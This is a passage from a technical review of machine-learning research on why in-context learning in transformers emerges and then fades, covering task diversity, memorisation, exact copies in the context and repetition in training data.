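*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) describes the same rise and fall, which it calls "forgetting". At its best, the model matched ridge regression's error on new tasks. By the end of training, its error was between those of the two ideal predictors, so the model had not fully become a memoriser.

The threshold depends on weight decay, model size and task length. Raventós and colleagues found that stronger weight decay lowered it, though the models then did worse overall. Making the four-layer model wider or deeper raised the threshold, but widening the larger model did not change it. The threshold also rose with task length, from about 16,000 tasks when each was a list of eight numbers to about 66,000 when each was a list of 32. This increase is modest compared with the growth in the number of tasks needed to cover the whole space densely, which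 is exponential in task length.

Mathematical work on linear attention explains why a model can manage with so few training tasks. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024), the model's disadvantage on new tasks begins to fall sharply once there are about as many training tasks as numbers defining each task. Wu, Zou and colleagues also proved in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (2024) that a single layer of linear attention needs only a small number of tasks. But linear attention is too simple to represent the memorising predictor, so this work cannot explain why a transformer that learns to generalise later stops doing so.

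Linear attention can still overfit by memorising individual prompts rather than recurring tasks. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, trained a linear attention model on a fixed set of prompts, each with its own task. With 10 prompts, the training loss fell close to zero while the loss on new prompts rose, and the model never went through a period of solving new tasks. With 100 prompts, the loss on new prompts fell steadily.

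### Simple first, accurate later

The model's ability to solve new tasks may rise and then fall because training favours simple solutions early on and accurate ones later. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) examined this idea with two-layer transformers.

| Tasks in the pool | Error on new tasks during training |
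|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | No clear dip; the model goes straight to memorising |
| 6 to 8 | A partial dip before the model memorises |
| 16 to 128 | Falls towards that of ridge regression, then rises to that of the memoriser |
| 182 to 256 | Falls, then partly rises; the model ends up between the two |
| 362 or more | Falls to about that of ridge regression and stays there |

The researchers also tracked each model's predictions on a task that all the pools shared. With larger pools, these predictions took a less direct path to those of the memorising predictor, passing closer to those of ridge regression on the way. The change therefore also affected a task the models had trained on, so it is unlikely to be just an artefact of testing on unfamiliar tasks.

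To explain it, Carroll and colleagues borrow a result from Bayesian statistics. After $n$ samples, the preferred solution is approximately the one with the lowest value of

$$n\ell + \lambda \log n$$

where $\ell$ is the solution's average loss and $\lambda$ is its complexity, roughly the number of parameters it effectively uses. Because $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, accuracy eventually outweighs simplicity.

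Suppose memorising has a loss 0.01 lower than the simpler solution but a complexity 20 higher. The simpler solution is favoured until about 20,000 samples. If a larger pool cuts the loss advantage to 0.001, the switch to memorising comes at about 250,000 samples. A larger pool also makes memorising more complex, which delays the switch further.

To test this, Carroll and colleagues measured the complexity of their trained models. Among the models that ended up memorising, complexity rose with the number of tasks and overtook that of ridge regression at around the pool sizes where fading began. It levelled off above 32 tasks, which they had not expected. They suggest that these models may not have fully memorised their tasks.

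The explanation has two larger gaps. Transformers learn by gradual changes to their weights, not by Bayesian inference, so the formula applies to training time only by analogy. The formula also implies that a model trained on any finite pool of tasks must eventually memorise them, but the models trained on 362 or more tasks never stopped using ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues could not determine whether the cause was limited capacity, too little training or something else.

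Wurgaft and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, apply similar reasoning directly to a model's behaviour. They describe the model as a mixture of the two ideal predictors, each weighted by how well it fits the data and how simple it is. In this account, a shift from one predictor to the other is a rational response to more evidence. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, object that the account assumes a preference for simplicity and a particular rate of learning, and then has to fit its parameters to the models it describes.

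Cagnetta and Christensen derive the order of learning from the data instead. In their experiment, every document belongs to one of $D$ topics, and each topic is a list of probabilities for the $K$ words in the vocabulary. The memorising predictor infers a document's topic and uses the stored probabilities for that topic. The generalising predictor counts how often each word has appeared so far in the document, adds one to each count, and divides by the new total. If a word makes up 4 of the first 10 in a document and the vocabulary has 32 words, its predicted probability is (4 + 1)/(10 + 32) = 5/42, or 12 per cent.

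To learn the counting rule, a model has to estimate about $K^2$ numbers, however many topics there are. To memorise the topics, it has to estimate about $DK$. With 32 words and 512 topics, that is about 1,000 numbers against 16,000, so the general rule comes first. The theory also predicts how quickly an ideal learner approaches the memorising predictor. After $N$ documents of $T$ words each, its average loss is still too high by about

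$$\frac{D(K-1)}{2NT}$$

With documents of 128 words, this is 0.048 after 1,280 documents and 0.005 after 12,800.

Transformers followed the predicted pattern, and the prediction needed no fitted parameters. Their loss on new topics fell, then rose as they specialised. But this compares training sets of different sizes, so it shows generalisation fading with more data, which may not be the same as fading with longer training. The theory also assumes the model has enough capacity to memorise every topic, so it does not explain why fading stops in large pools of topics.

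### More than two strategies

A model may have more than two strategies available. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. In the sequence A, B, A, B, A, C, for example, A makes up half of all the states, while B follows A twice and C follows it once. A model can use either the overall frequencies or these transitions, and it can use them either to predict the next state directly or to identify a memorised chain, which makes four strategies.

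With 128 training chains, the model's error on both familiar and new chains dropped at about 600 steps, when it began to predict from the transitions in its context. The error then rose again only for new chains, as the model went back to identifying chains it had memorised.

Park and colleagues then described each model as a mixture of the four strategies. Using proportions estimated only from training chains, they could predict how the error on new chains would rise and fall. This is good evidence that the model stops generalising because it is already changing strategy on familiar data. They also found preliminary evidence for this inside the network. They could reconstruct the training chains' probabilities from the model's feed-forward neurons after it returned to memorising, but not while it was generalising.

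Gibson and colleagues used a similar task to study what sets the limits of the fading. They estimate the lower threshold at about 94 chains. Of 64 models trained on that number of chains, differing only in random seed, some learned to generalise early and the rest did not learn to during the run. Slowing the learning of the circuit that generalises doubled the threshold. Giving the model the identity of each chain, which speeds up memorising, raised it tenfold. Both results fit the idea that the lower threshold depends on how fast the model learns to generalise relative to how fast it memorises.

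The upper threshold, beyond which generalisation should last, is harder to locate because the training loss keeps falling slowly. Gibson and colleagues estimated it at about 7,000 chains from how long generalisation lasted in smaller pools. Extrapolating from the share of chains that models memorised gave about 5,000.

In the memorising circuit, one part summarises the context to identify the chain, and a later part turns that summary into a prediction. Replacing the summary of one sequence with that of a sequence from another chain made the model's predictions follow the other chain. The researchers also built a simplified version of this circuit, in which memorising stopped being useful at a tenth as many chains when one layer was removed from the later part. Adding a layer to the earlier part made little difference.

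A large pool of tasks may therefore keep a model generalising because the network lacks the capacity to store and retrieve that many, which would answer the question Carroll and colleagues left open. In regression, a bigger four-layer model had a higher threshold, which is consistent with this explanation. But if capacity were the only limit, widening the larger regression model should also have raised its threshold, and it did not.

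### Generalising as unfinished memorising

The explanations so far treat generalising and memorising as separate solutions. Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that, in linear regression, the generalising solution is roughly an unfinished version of the memorising one.

The theory concerns kernel regression, a method that compares a new input with every training input using a fixed measure of similarity. Kernel regression only learns how to combine features it has from the start, whereas a transformer can develop new features and circuits during training. Kernel regression learns simple functions before complicated ones. A function is simple here if its terms have a low degree, meaning that they multiply few quantities together.

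Turnbull and Simon break the memorising predictor down into terms of increasing degree. The first-degree term applies the average training task to the new input. The important third-degree term multiplies each answer in the context by its input and by the new input. If the average training task is zero and each number in an input has variance $1/d$, this term gives the prediction

$$\hat{y} \approx \frac{d}{L+d+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i x_i\right)^\top x$$

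where $L$ is the number of examples in the context, $d$ is the number of values in each input and $x$ is the new input. Nothing in this formula refers to a particular training task, so it works on new tasks too. It is a crude form of ridge regression. On average it recovers a fraction $L/(L+d+1)$ of the true task, which is 64 per cent with 16 examples and eight values, and 96 per cent with 96 examples and three values.

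The higher-degree terms depend on finer details of the pool, which are described by its cumulants. The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the variance, the third measures lopsidedness, and the fourth, or kurtosis, compares the weight of the tails with that of a normal distribution. All cumulants of a normal distribution beyond the second are zero, but a finite pool drawn from it has some that are not, because of chance in the sampling. For example, the tasks +1 and −1 have the same mean and variance as a standard normal distribution, but their fourth cumulant is −2.

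| Degree of the term | New information about the pool |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mean |
| 3 | Variance |
| 5 | Third cumulant |
| 7 | Fourth cumulant |

The terms above the third degree that depend on these higher cumulants therefore capture how the pool differs from the distribution it came from. Learning them lowers the training loss and pulls the model's estimates towards the training tasks. On this account, a model that solves new tasks has learned the first few terms of the memorising predictor but not yet the rest.

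Showing the whole process with kernel regression would take too many samples, so Turnbull and Simon also trained networks whose first layer is random and fixed, leaving only the output layer to learn. With eight training tasks, the error on new tasks was lowest once the network had learned the third-degree term. It rose again after about 10 million sequences, as the fifth-degree terms appeared. In-context learning can therefore fade in a model that cannot form new circuits, so fading does not require competition between learned circuits, at least in regression.

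The researchers also trained such a network on only four tasks, each a list of three numbers. They chose the tasks to have a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction, which places them at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The network learned to solve new tasks almost perfectly and still had not memorised the original four after almost a billion sequences. This was a single run, and the theory implies that the network would eventually memorise them.

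A transformer can develop new features, so it might memorise in a different way. To check, Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on three pools of 256 tasks. All three pools had a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction. In two of them, every task had an exact opposite, which makes the third and all other odd cumulants zero.

| Pool | Size of the fourth cumulant | Result |
|---|---|---|
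| Random tasks | 5.2 to 5.7 | The model generalised, then memorised |
| Opposite pairs, reduced fourth cumulant | 2.4 | The model memorised later |
| Opposite pairs, almost no fourth cumulant | At most 0.002 | The model kept generalising throughout the run |

This is the clearest evidence that the number of tasks does not alone determine how long generalisation lasts. The run had 300,000 steps, or about 75,000 sequences for each task, so the model had ample opportunity to memorise. Pairing the tasks also did not make memorising faster, even though a model that stores one task of a pair could get the other by reversing its signs.

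The experiment does not completely isolate the fourth cumulant. The first pool also differs from the other two in its odd cumulants, and the researchers kept the sixth cumulant small when they constructed the paired pools. The comparison between the two paired pools is cleaner, and the model again memorised sooner when the fourth cumulant was larger. It is unknown what would have happened after 300,000 steps, but the theory predicts that the model would eventually have moved towards the memorising predictor, because that predictor still had a lower training loss.

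The theory also suggests why larger pools help. The unwanted cumulants shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tasks, so quadrupling the tasks roughly halves them. Turnbull and Simon conclude that how closely the tasks resemble a normal distribution matters, not how many there are. This goes a little further than their evidence, because they tested transformers with only one pool size. The theory also doesn't explain the task-diversity threshold. It predicts that a larger pool slows memorising, but Raventós and colleagues found that with enough tasks, more training moves a transformer away from memorising.

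### Tasks from outside the training range

In all these experiments, the new tasks come from the same distribution as the training pool. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) also uses linear functions, but tests models on tasks from a region that training never covered. The training tasks came from only part of the surface of a sphere, and an angle set the size of that part.

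When the angle was small, the transformers specialised and did badly on tasks from elsewhere on the sphere. From about 45 degrees, they could also solve tasks from the rest of the surface and from inside the sphere, although every training task lay on the surface. The breadth of the training tasks therefore matters as well as their number, because a model trained on many tasks from a narrow region may still fail at tasks outside it.

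Specialising also helped when the context contained few examples. The specialised models then did better than ordinary least squares, the standard general method, on tasks from their own region, because training had already narrowed down the likely answers, which made up for the lack of data. At an angle of 15 degrees, however, the specialised model did worse than least squares when the context was long, even on tasks from its own region.

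These results compare trained models, so they do not show whether the broader ability would fade with more training. The ability might be less likely to fade than in the pool experiments, because a model that sees tasks from a continuous region cannot improve by memorising a short list of them, though it can still improve by learning the region's boundaries.

### How far this carries over to classification

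The regression results are a good guide to classification when the training data contain a pool of labelling schemes. As the number of schemes increased in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, the results went from almost immediate memorising to longer-lasting generalisation, the same order that Carroll and colleagues found in regression.

Omniglot is a looser match. Each character keeps the same label throughout training, so in regression terms there is only one task. A regression model with one task memorises it immediately, but transformers trained on Omniglot learn to use the context first, probably because the single task is complicated, with up to 12,800 labels to store. Explanations based on complexity can account for this because they depend on how much a model has to store, whereas a prediction based only on the number of tasks would be wrong.

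Memorising also has a different benefit in regression than on Omniglot. In regression, the memorising predictor is more accurate on training tasks, which explains why a model ends up using it. In the all-bursty Omniglot experiments, stored labels can only make the model more confident, not more accurate. The regression theories can therefore explain why the simpler strategy comes first on Omniglot, but not why the model later stops using it.

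The model also loses something different in each case. A regression model that has memorised its tasks still relies on which answer the context pairs with each input, whereas CIWL ignores these pairings. The mechanism Turnbull and Simon describe relies on linear tasks and normally distributed inputs, and they leave nonlinear tasks and natural language to future work. Nobody has shown that matching a drawing to another drawing of the same character is an early stage of memorising its label.

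The effect of model size seems to reverse between tasks. Wider models kept more of their in-context learning on Omniglot, but Park and colleagues found that on Markov chains, a model four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before it generalised from transitions at all, presumably because the extra width made memorising faster. When they reduced the number of states in each chain from ten to two, which made the chains easier to store, the models almost never generalised this way, even with 2,048 chains. They warn that general claims about in-context learning may not hold in every setting. A remedy that involves changing a model's size would therefore need testing on each kind of task.

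## Why do exact copies in a training sequence help, and do they make in-context learning last?

To learn from context on Omniglot, a model normally has to match the query with a different drawing of the same character. Two groups of researchers made this easier by putting the query drawing itself into the context, next to its label. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Across Modalities*, used these copies to help in-context learning (ICL) form on data where it normally doesn't. ICL emerged more easily and faded more slowly, but it still faded. Singh and colleagues (2025) used copies to remove the advantage of CIWL, the hybrid strategy that replaces ICL, and in their experiments ICL showed no sign of fading.

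### How a copy breaks the deadlock

The two heads of the induction circuit help only together, so training does little to improve the previous-token head until the induction head can match the query with the right drawing.

An exact copy makes matching almost trivial. Suppose the network turns each drawing into a vector of length 1 made up of 64 numbers, and a head scores two drawings by their dot product, the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. A vector scores 1 with itself, while two unrelated vectors typically score only about 0.1 in magnitude. A copy of the query therefore stands out even if the network has learned nothing about handwriting. To match a different drawing of the same character, the network must first learn to give the two drawings similar vectors.

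The head still has to learn to compare vectors directly, but this is much simpler than learning what makes two drawings the same character. According to Bratulić and colleagues, the previous-token head can then form early, because the information it carries is useful almost at once. They believe text offers the same shortcut, because words recur exactly and language models give synonyms similar vectors.

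This argument explains why ICL would form more easily, but not why it would last. The model can still replace a strategy it learned quickly with one that takes longer to learn but reaches a lower loss.

### One copy can be enough

Bratulić and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on 1,600 Omniglot characters, in the usual format of eight image-label pairs and a query. In 90 per cent of the training sequences, the context contained the query's class. The other 10 per cent were "standard" sequences, with eight characters from other classes, so the model could get the answer only by recall. They ran each setting with three seeds for about a million steps, then tested ICL on 23 held-out characters, using either two characters with four examples each or four with two each.

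They compared four ways of including the query's class in the context.

| Items from the query's class | Does ICL emerge? | How much does it fade? |
|---|---|---|
| Three different drawings | Yes | Most |
| Three copies of the query | Yes, with the best results | Least |
| One different drawing | No | Nothing to lose |
| One copy of the query | Yes | Less than with three different drawings |

A single copy therefore achieved what otherwise required several drawings of the same character. With 7,200 drawings of 992 characters, a model trained with copies on equally common characters also did better at ICL than one trained without copies on a skewed (Zipfian) distribution.

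Copies did not noticeably reduce recall either. This is not very surprising, because the standard sequences forced every model to learn the labels.

The improvement in ICL extended beyond finding identical images, since the test required the models to match different drawings of the same unfamiliar character. Learning to recall labels may have helped, because it teaches the network to give drawings of one character similar vectors. A head that has learned to look for an identical vector can then also find a similar one.

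The first version of *What Matters for In-Context Learning* (Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) reports that copies only reduced the decline in ICL, which was transient with every kind of sequence the researchers tried. The runs were also fairly short, at a million steps of 16 sequences each, or 16 million sequences in total. The 2023 experiments by Singh and colleagues reached that number after 500,000 of their 50 million steps.

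### What the attention heads do

To test whether copies help the previous-token head form, Bratulić and colleagues trained a smaller, three-layer transformer with one head per layer, which makes it easier to see what each layer does. They tracked where the heads attended on ICL test sequences, and compared training with three copies against training with three different drawings.

| Attention | What it indicates | With copies | Without copies |
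|---|---|---|---|
| From each label to the image before it, middle layer | A previous-token head | High, then slightly lower as ICL fades | Low |
| From the query to the correct labels, last layer | Retrieval of the answer | High, then falls with ICL | Low |
| Between image positions, middle layer | Telling images from labels | Rises as ICL fades | High |
| From the query to other images of its class, last layer | Matching without retrieval | Rises as ICL fades | High |

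The previous-token head appeared within the first 30,000 steps, but only in the model trained with copies. At 65,000 steps, that model was good at ICL, while the one trained without copies had not learned it at all. This fits the proposed mechanism well, since copies should help that head form.

The last row of the table complicates this account. The model trained without copies learned to match the query with other images of the same class, but it failed because it attended to those images and not to their labels, so it had no label to copy. Matching may have developed too late, after recall had removed most of the training pressure to form the rest of the circuit, but the study does not establish this order.

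The measurements are also correlational, because Bratulić and colleagues did not disable the previous-token head or supply a ready-made matching function to a model trained without copies. Copies change other things too, such as the consistency of the clues, since three identical items with the same label are a more consistent clue than three different ones.

ICL then faded in this small model even with copies. The query stopped attending to the correct labels, and the model came to resemble the one that had never learned ICL. An earlier version of the paper by Bratulić and colleagues links the decline to the progress of recall. ICL also faded in a three-layer model trained with a single copy.

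### Photographs

Copies made a larger difference on images that are harder to match. With three copies of the query, Bratulić and colleagues got ICL to emerge on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and DTD, where bursty sequences alone had failed. Recall developed at a somewhat different speed but reached the same level by the end of the 500,000 steps.

The researchers call the resulting ICL strong, but it is strong only compared with the models that never learned it. With four unfamiliar classes, accuracy stayed below 50 per cent, while guessing would give 25 per cent.

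They attribute ICL's failure without copies to the difficulty of matching photographs and textures. The small number of classes may also have contributed. The three datasets had only 80, 91 and 37 training classes, and ICL on Omniglot was also poor and unstable without copies when there were 600 classes or fewer.

Their experiments with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, help distinguish between the two explanations. They trained models on 15, 50, 100 or 950 ImageNet classes and tested them on 10 others. Without copies, ICL did not emerge even with 950 classes. On Omniglot, 1,000 characters had been enough for fairly good but unstable ICL, so a shortage of classes cannot fully explain the failure on photographs.

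With copies, ICL emerged for every number of classes tested. With only 15 classes, results were best when the researchers also added label noise, giving some sequences a wrong label to make recall less reliable. They put copies in only 80 per cent of the sequences that contained the query's class, because this gave slightly better and more stable results than using copies in all of them.

These experiments are better evidence that copies help ICL emerge than that they help it last. The runs with 15 classes ended after 100,000 steps, or 1.6 million sequences, whereas ICL on Omniglot typically faded over much longer periods.

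### Brain recordings

The most ambitious test used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Bratulić and colleagues used five datasets in which people imagined moving a part of the body, such as the left hand or the feet, and the model had to identify the body part from the EEG signal. These signals vary greatly from person to person, so a system that could adapt to a new user from a few examples, without retraining, would be useful.

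The researchers trained models on four datasets and tested them on the fifth, repeating this for three choices of test dataset. Each test had three kinds of imagined movement with three examples of each, and the examples came from a different person than the query. The table gives the average accuracy and standard deviation over three runs, in per cent. Guessing gives 33.3 per cent.

| Training sequences | BNCI | HGD | Zhou |
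|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty | 33.5 ± 0.3 | 33.6 ± 0.4 | 33.3 ± 0.4 |
| Bursty, with label noise | 35.2 ± 0.7 | 35.6 ± 0.4 | 38.8 ± 1.2 |
| Bursty, with label noise and copies | 37.6 ± 0.5 | 39.7 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.3 |

Copies improved accuracy by 2.4, 4.1 and 8.8 percentage points over label noise alone. These gains exceed the variation between runs, so they are probably real but small. On BNCI, the best model was only about four points better than guessing, which is far too little for a practical device.

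The table has no row for copies without label noise, so it cannot show the effect of copies alone. The effects of the two changes may depend on each other. Copies make it easier to learn from context, while label noise increases the training pressure to do so when there are few classes to memorise.

The reported results may also be slightly too high, because Bratulić and colleagues chose the share of copies, the amount of label noise and the length of training separately for each held-out dataset. If they based these choices on accuracy on that dataset, accuracy on an entirely new dataset would probably be lower. The choice of training length is especially important because in-context learning can fade, and stopping training before it does would hide the decline.

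Most of the imagined movements in the tests also occur in the training datasets. The experiment therefore mainly shows that a model can adapt to new people and recording conditions, not that it can learn new kinds of movement.

### Repetition in ordinary text

Bratulić and colleagues suggest that exact repetition is one reason language models learn from context and keep doing so. To measure how common it is, they counted repeated n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) in Wikipedia and in two collections of web pages, OpenWebText and C4. They processed 50 million tokens in windows of 2,048. On average, a window contained more than ten repeated 10-grams, and even runs of 20 tokens recurred. The rates differed considerably across the three collections.

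One example is a Wikipedia list of centaurs. Several entries repeat that the centaur "attended Pirithous' wedding, fought against the Lapiths", and then add whether he fled or who killed him. A model that has read a few of these entries can predict much of the next one by copying.

The count probably makes long repetitions look more common than they are. If overlapping n-grams count separately, one repeated 20-token passage contains 11 repeated 10-grams, so one passage like this per window would produce the reported figure. An average can also hide large differences between documents, because lists and standard legal notices repeat far more than most prose.

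A bigger limitation is that the count involves no language model. It shows that text contains repetition, but not whether the repetition causes ICL or preserves it. Text also differs from the Omniglot sequences in many other ways, including its rare words, its ambiguity and how hard it is to predict from memory. To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers would have to change the repetition or its role in training. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes such an experiment, in which language models get no training signal from tokens they could have copied.

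Some evidence suggests that repetition in text is not enough to make in-context learning last. Pythia-1.4B trained on ordinary text, which is full of exact repeats, but still lost its ability to complete syllogisms with unseen tokens. The repeats may have preserved its use of familiar tokens but not this more general ability.

*Contrast Matters* showed in fine-tuning experiments that too many close matches can also make a language model copy carelessly. During training on translation, the models' use of relevant examples declined steadily when they were trained with random examples, but held up when the examples were similar to the input.

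The researchers tested whether models copied answers without matching the input to an example. They put a paraphrase of the input among the examples and shuffled the answers. A model that matches properly should give the answer next to the paraphrase, even though that answer is now wrong. Models trained only on similar examples were more likely to give one of the other answers, so their copying depended less on the examples' content.

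Fine-tuning worked best on a mixture of prompts, some with random examples, some with similar ones, and some with one similar example among random ones. In some prompts, the researchers also replaced an example with a paraphrase of the input and its correct answer, which is about as close to an exact copy as the task allows. Models trained without these paraphrases made less use of very close matches in the tests. Near-copies therefore seem to help language models too, as long as the model also has to deal with irrelevant examples. But this evidence comes from fine-tuning models that already had ICL, not from pretraining.

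### When the context item is the query

Singh and colleagues had a different reason for trying copies. In their toy model, ICL lasts if it is quicker to learn than CIWL and can reach an equally low loss. ICL was already quicker to learn on their data, so they looked for a way to make its final loss as low as CIWL's.

The researchers suspected that ICL was at a disadvantage because it has to match drawings that vary, while CIWL uses a fixed representation of the label.

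A simple calculation shows why variation would matter. Suppose a head has to choose between two labels, and gives the right one a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-10s}}$$

where $s$ is the similarity between the query and the item that the head compares it with. The similarity to the wrong item is zero.

| What the head compares the query with | Similarity | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Another drawing of the character | 0.5 or 0.9, equally often | 0.0034 |
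| A fixed representation of the label | 0.7 | 0.0009 |
| An exact copy of the query | 1 | 0.00005 |

The average similarity is the same in the first two rows, but the loss is almost four times as high when the similarity varies, because a poor match raises the loss more than a good match lowers it. (In a real model, the similarity under CIWL also varies because the query varies, but it should vary less.) An exact copy removes this disadvantage of ICL.

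Singh and colleagues tested the idea in their two-layer transformer by replacing the relevant context drawing with a copy of the query. Each character still had 20 drawings and a fixed label, so CIWL was as easy as before. With copies, the score on the flip test rose to one and stayed there instead of falling to zero, so the model kept following the context even when it contradicted the stored label.

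They repeated the experiment with the 12-layer transformer from 2023, using three copies of the query among eight context items. ICL again showed no sign of declining. This is weaker evidence that copies make ICL last, because fading takes much longer in the larger model. Even with ordinary sequences, ICL had not fully faded when the run ended, so a slow or late decline with copies could have gone undetected.

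The flip test also uses characters from training. A score of one means that the model follows the context rather than its memory. It does not show how well the model would handle unfamiliar characters, which Bratulić and colleagues measured.

Both groups' explanations may be right, because they concern different stages of training. Easier matching would help ICL form, and more confident matching would help it compete later. Neither group tested the two effects separately, for example by using copies only until ICL had formed.

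### Why it lasted in one study and faded in the other

If copies remove the disadvantage of ICL, it is puzzling that ICL still faded in the three-layer model. The experiments differ in several ways.

| Model | Sequences that context cannot solve | Training sequences seen | ICL with copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bratulić and colleagues, 12 layers | 10% | About 16 million | Fades slowly |
| Bratulić and colleagues, 3 layers | 10% | At most 32 million | Fades |
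| Singh and colleagues, 2 layers | None | About 20 million or more | Lasts |
| Singh and colleagues, 12 layers | None | Too few for ordinary ICL to fade fully | No decline during the run |

The number of training sequences does not explain the difference by itself, because ICL lasted in the two-layer model for at least roughly as many sequences as it took to fade in the three-layer one. But the same number of sequences can involve very different amounts of memorising. Each of the 1,600 characters that Bratulić and colleagues used is the query about 10,000 times in 16 million sequences, whereas each of Singh and colleagues' 12,800 characters is the query about 1,600 times in 20 million sequences.

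The learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, also differed. Bratulić and colleagues used a rate that peaked at 0.0006 and then decreased. Singh and colleagues used 0.00001 for the small model, so their models may have been at an earlier stage of training than the number of sequences suggests. Copies did have an effect in the two-layer model, because ICL faded without them under otherwise identical conditions. But these differences leave open whether ICL would have lasted through much more memorising.

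The standard sequences are probably the most important difference. On these, a model that uses only its context has to guess among 1,600 labels, which gives a loss of $\ln 1600$, about 7.4. If one sequence in ten is standard, the average loss is about 0.74 even if the model solves all the others perfectly. This is hundreds of times the disadvantage from imperfect matching in the illustration above. Copies don't reduce this loss, and the model can lower it only by memorising the labels.

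In the toy model, such a remaining loss would act like the offset that makes ICL fade. Copies would remove one source of the offset, but the standard sequences would keep another. Once the model has memorised the labels, it no longer needs context for any sequence, and ICL can decline if it competes with recall for the same heads. The competing strategy is also different here, because the standard sequences reward pure recall, whereas Singh and colleagues' models turned to CIWL.

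Other results are consistent with this explanation. ICL also faded in the experiments by Chan, Chen and colleagues in which one context in ten contained no relevant example. In the first version of their study, Bratulić and colleagues nearly eliminated the fading in a setting without standard sequences. They treated every drawing as its own class, so any context item from the query's class was the same drawing, apart from slight changes such as cropping. However, this also raised the number of classes from 1,600 to 28,800 and made recall much harder, so it is unclear which change reduced the fading.

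Model size could explain why fading was so clear in the three-layer model. It had one head per layer, so when the middle layer began to attend between images, that layer had no second head to keep attending from labels to the previous image. The two-layer model had eight heads per layer. But a shortage of heads cannot be the whole explanation, because ICL also faded somewhat in Bratulić and colleagues' 12-layer model, which had eight heads per layer.

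Copies do not protect ICL against every cause of fading. In Nguyen and Reddy's experiments, the context always contained an exact copy of the query, yet ICL faded when weight decay was stronger in the attention head than in the rest of the network. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports fading in a one-layer transformer that never learns induction heads. Easier matching could not prevent fading there, because the model's strategy does not involve matching items.

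The results with standard sequences probably apply better to language models, because pretraining also keeps rewarding recall, no matter how much of the text is repeated.

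## Does it matter whether data repeats within a sequence or across the training set?

Suppose a news story mentions Mara Quill three times. This is within-sequence repetition, and a model can predict "Quill" after the second and third "Mara" by looking back at the first mention. Now suppose the story gives the name only once, but the training data contain three copies of the story, each in a different training sequence. This is across-sample repetition. Looking back no longer helps, so the model can predict "Quill" only if it learned the name from an earlier copy.

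In small experiments, in-context learning (ICL) can appear sooner when data repeats within a sequence, and also when it repeats across samples. The second result is surprising, because one would expect repetition within a sequence to favour ICL and repetition across samples to favour recall.

### Why attention takes time to find the right token

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied how long a model takes to learn to attend to the one token that matters. In their simplest task, a sequence has $T$ tokens, each a random list of $d$ numbers. The right answer is a fixed transformation $W^*$ of the last token, and the other tokens are irrelevant. A simplified model predicts

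$$y = W \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\alpha_t$ is that position's share of the attention. The model has to learn both $W$ and the shares.

At the start, $W$ is zero and every token's share of the mix is $1/T$. With 512 tokens, the relevant one supplies only 0.2 per cent of the mix, so $W$ improves very slowly. Attention can't improve while $W$ is zero, because changing the mix has no effect on the answer. Once $W$ is partly right, attending more to the relevant token lowers the loss, and the cleaner mix then helps $W$ improve further. The loss therefore plateaus for a long time and then drops suddenly.

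Let $w$ measure how far $W$ has moved towards $W^*$, let $\Delta a$ be the relevant token's lead in attention score, and let $B$ be the number of times that token occurs in the sequence. Near the start of training,

$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx \frac{B}{\sqrt{d}\,T}(1 + \Delta a), \qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt} \approx \frac{B}{\sqrt{d}\,T}\,w$$

and the time needed to reduce the loss by a fraction $\varepsilon$ is about

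$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\,T}{2B}\ln\left(\frac{2\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T}{B}\right)$$

In simulations, the plateau grew almost exactly in proportion to $T\sqrt{d}/B$. Doubling the sequence length doubled the plateau. Including the relevant token four times cut it to about a quarter, because while attention is still uniform, four copies together receive four times as much attention as one.

Across-sample repetition works less directly. With probability $p$, the researchers replaced the relevant token with one particular vector, the same in every sequence where they did this. The model gets more practice with that vector, so the part of $W$ that handles it improves early. This is enough to start shifting attention to the right position, which then helps the model learn the rest of $W$. The theory predicts that the plateau shrinks by a factor of

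$$\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}$$

If a quarter of the sequences contain the repeated vector, the factor is 2.1 for $d = 64$ and 4.1 for $d = 256$. The model also improved sooner on sequences without the repeated vector. But this advantage is temporary, because the model trains less on everything else and eventually learns more slowly than it would without repetition.

The simplified model assigns attention by position, whereas a real transformer also uses the content of the tokens. Zucchet and colleagues therefore trained ordinary two-layer transformers on a version of the task in which the relevant token appeared at a random position with a marker. Both kinds of repetition again shortened the plateau, but the exponents differed from those of the simplified model. The plateau's length grew as $T^{0.80}d^{1.29}$ and shrank as $B^{-0.80}$. The theory seems to predict the direction of each effect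 reliably, but not its size.

### A task that needs an induction head

The next experiments used associative recall, a task that transformers usually solve with an induction head. Each sequence contains pairs of tokens, such as Y I, A X, U R, Z Y and C A, followed by a query, such as Z. The right answer here is Y, the token paired with Z. The pairings change in every sequence, so memorising them doesn't help.

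Without repetition, the number of training steps needed to reach 5 per cent accuracy was about

$$0.55\,N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\,N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

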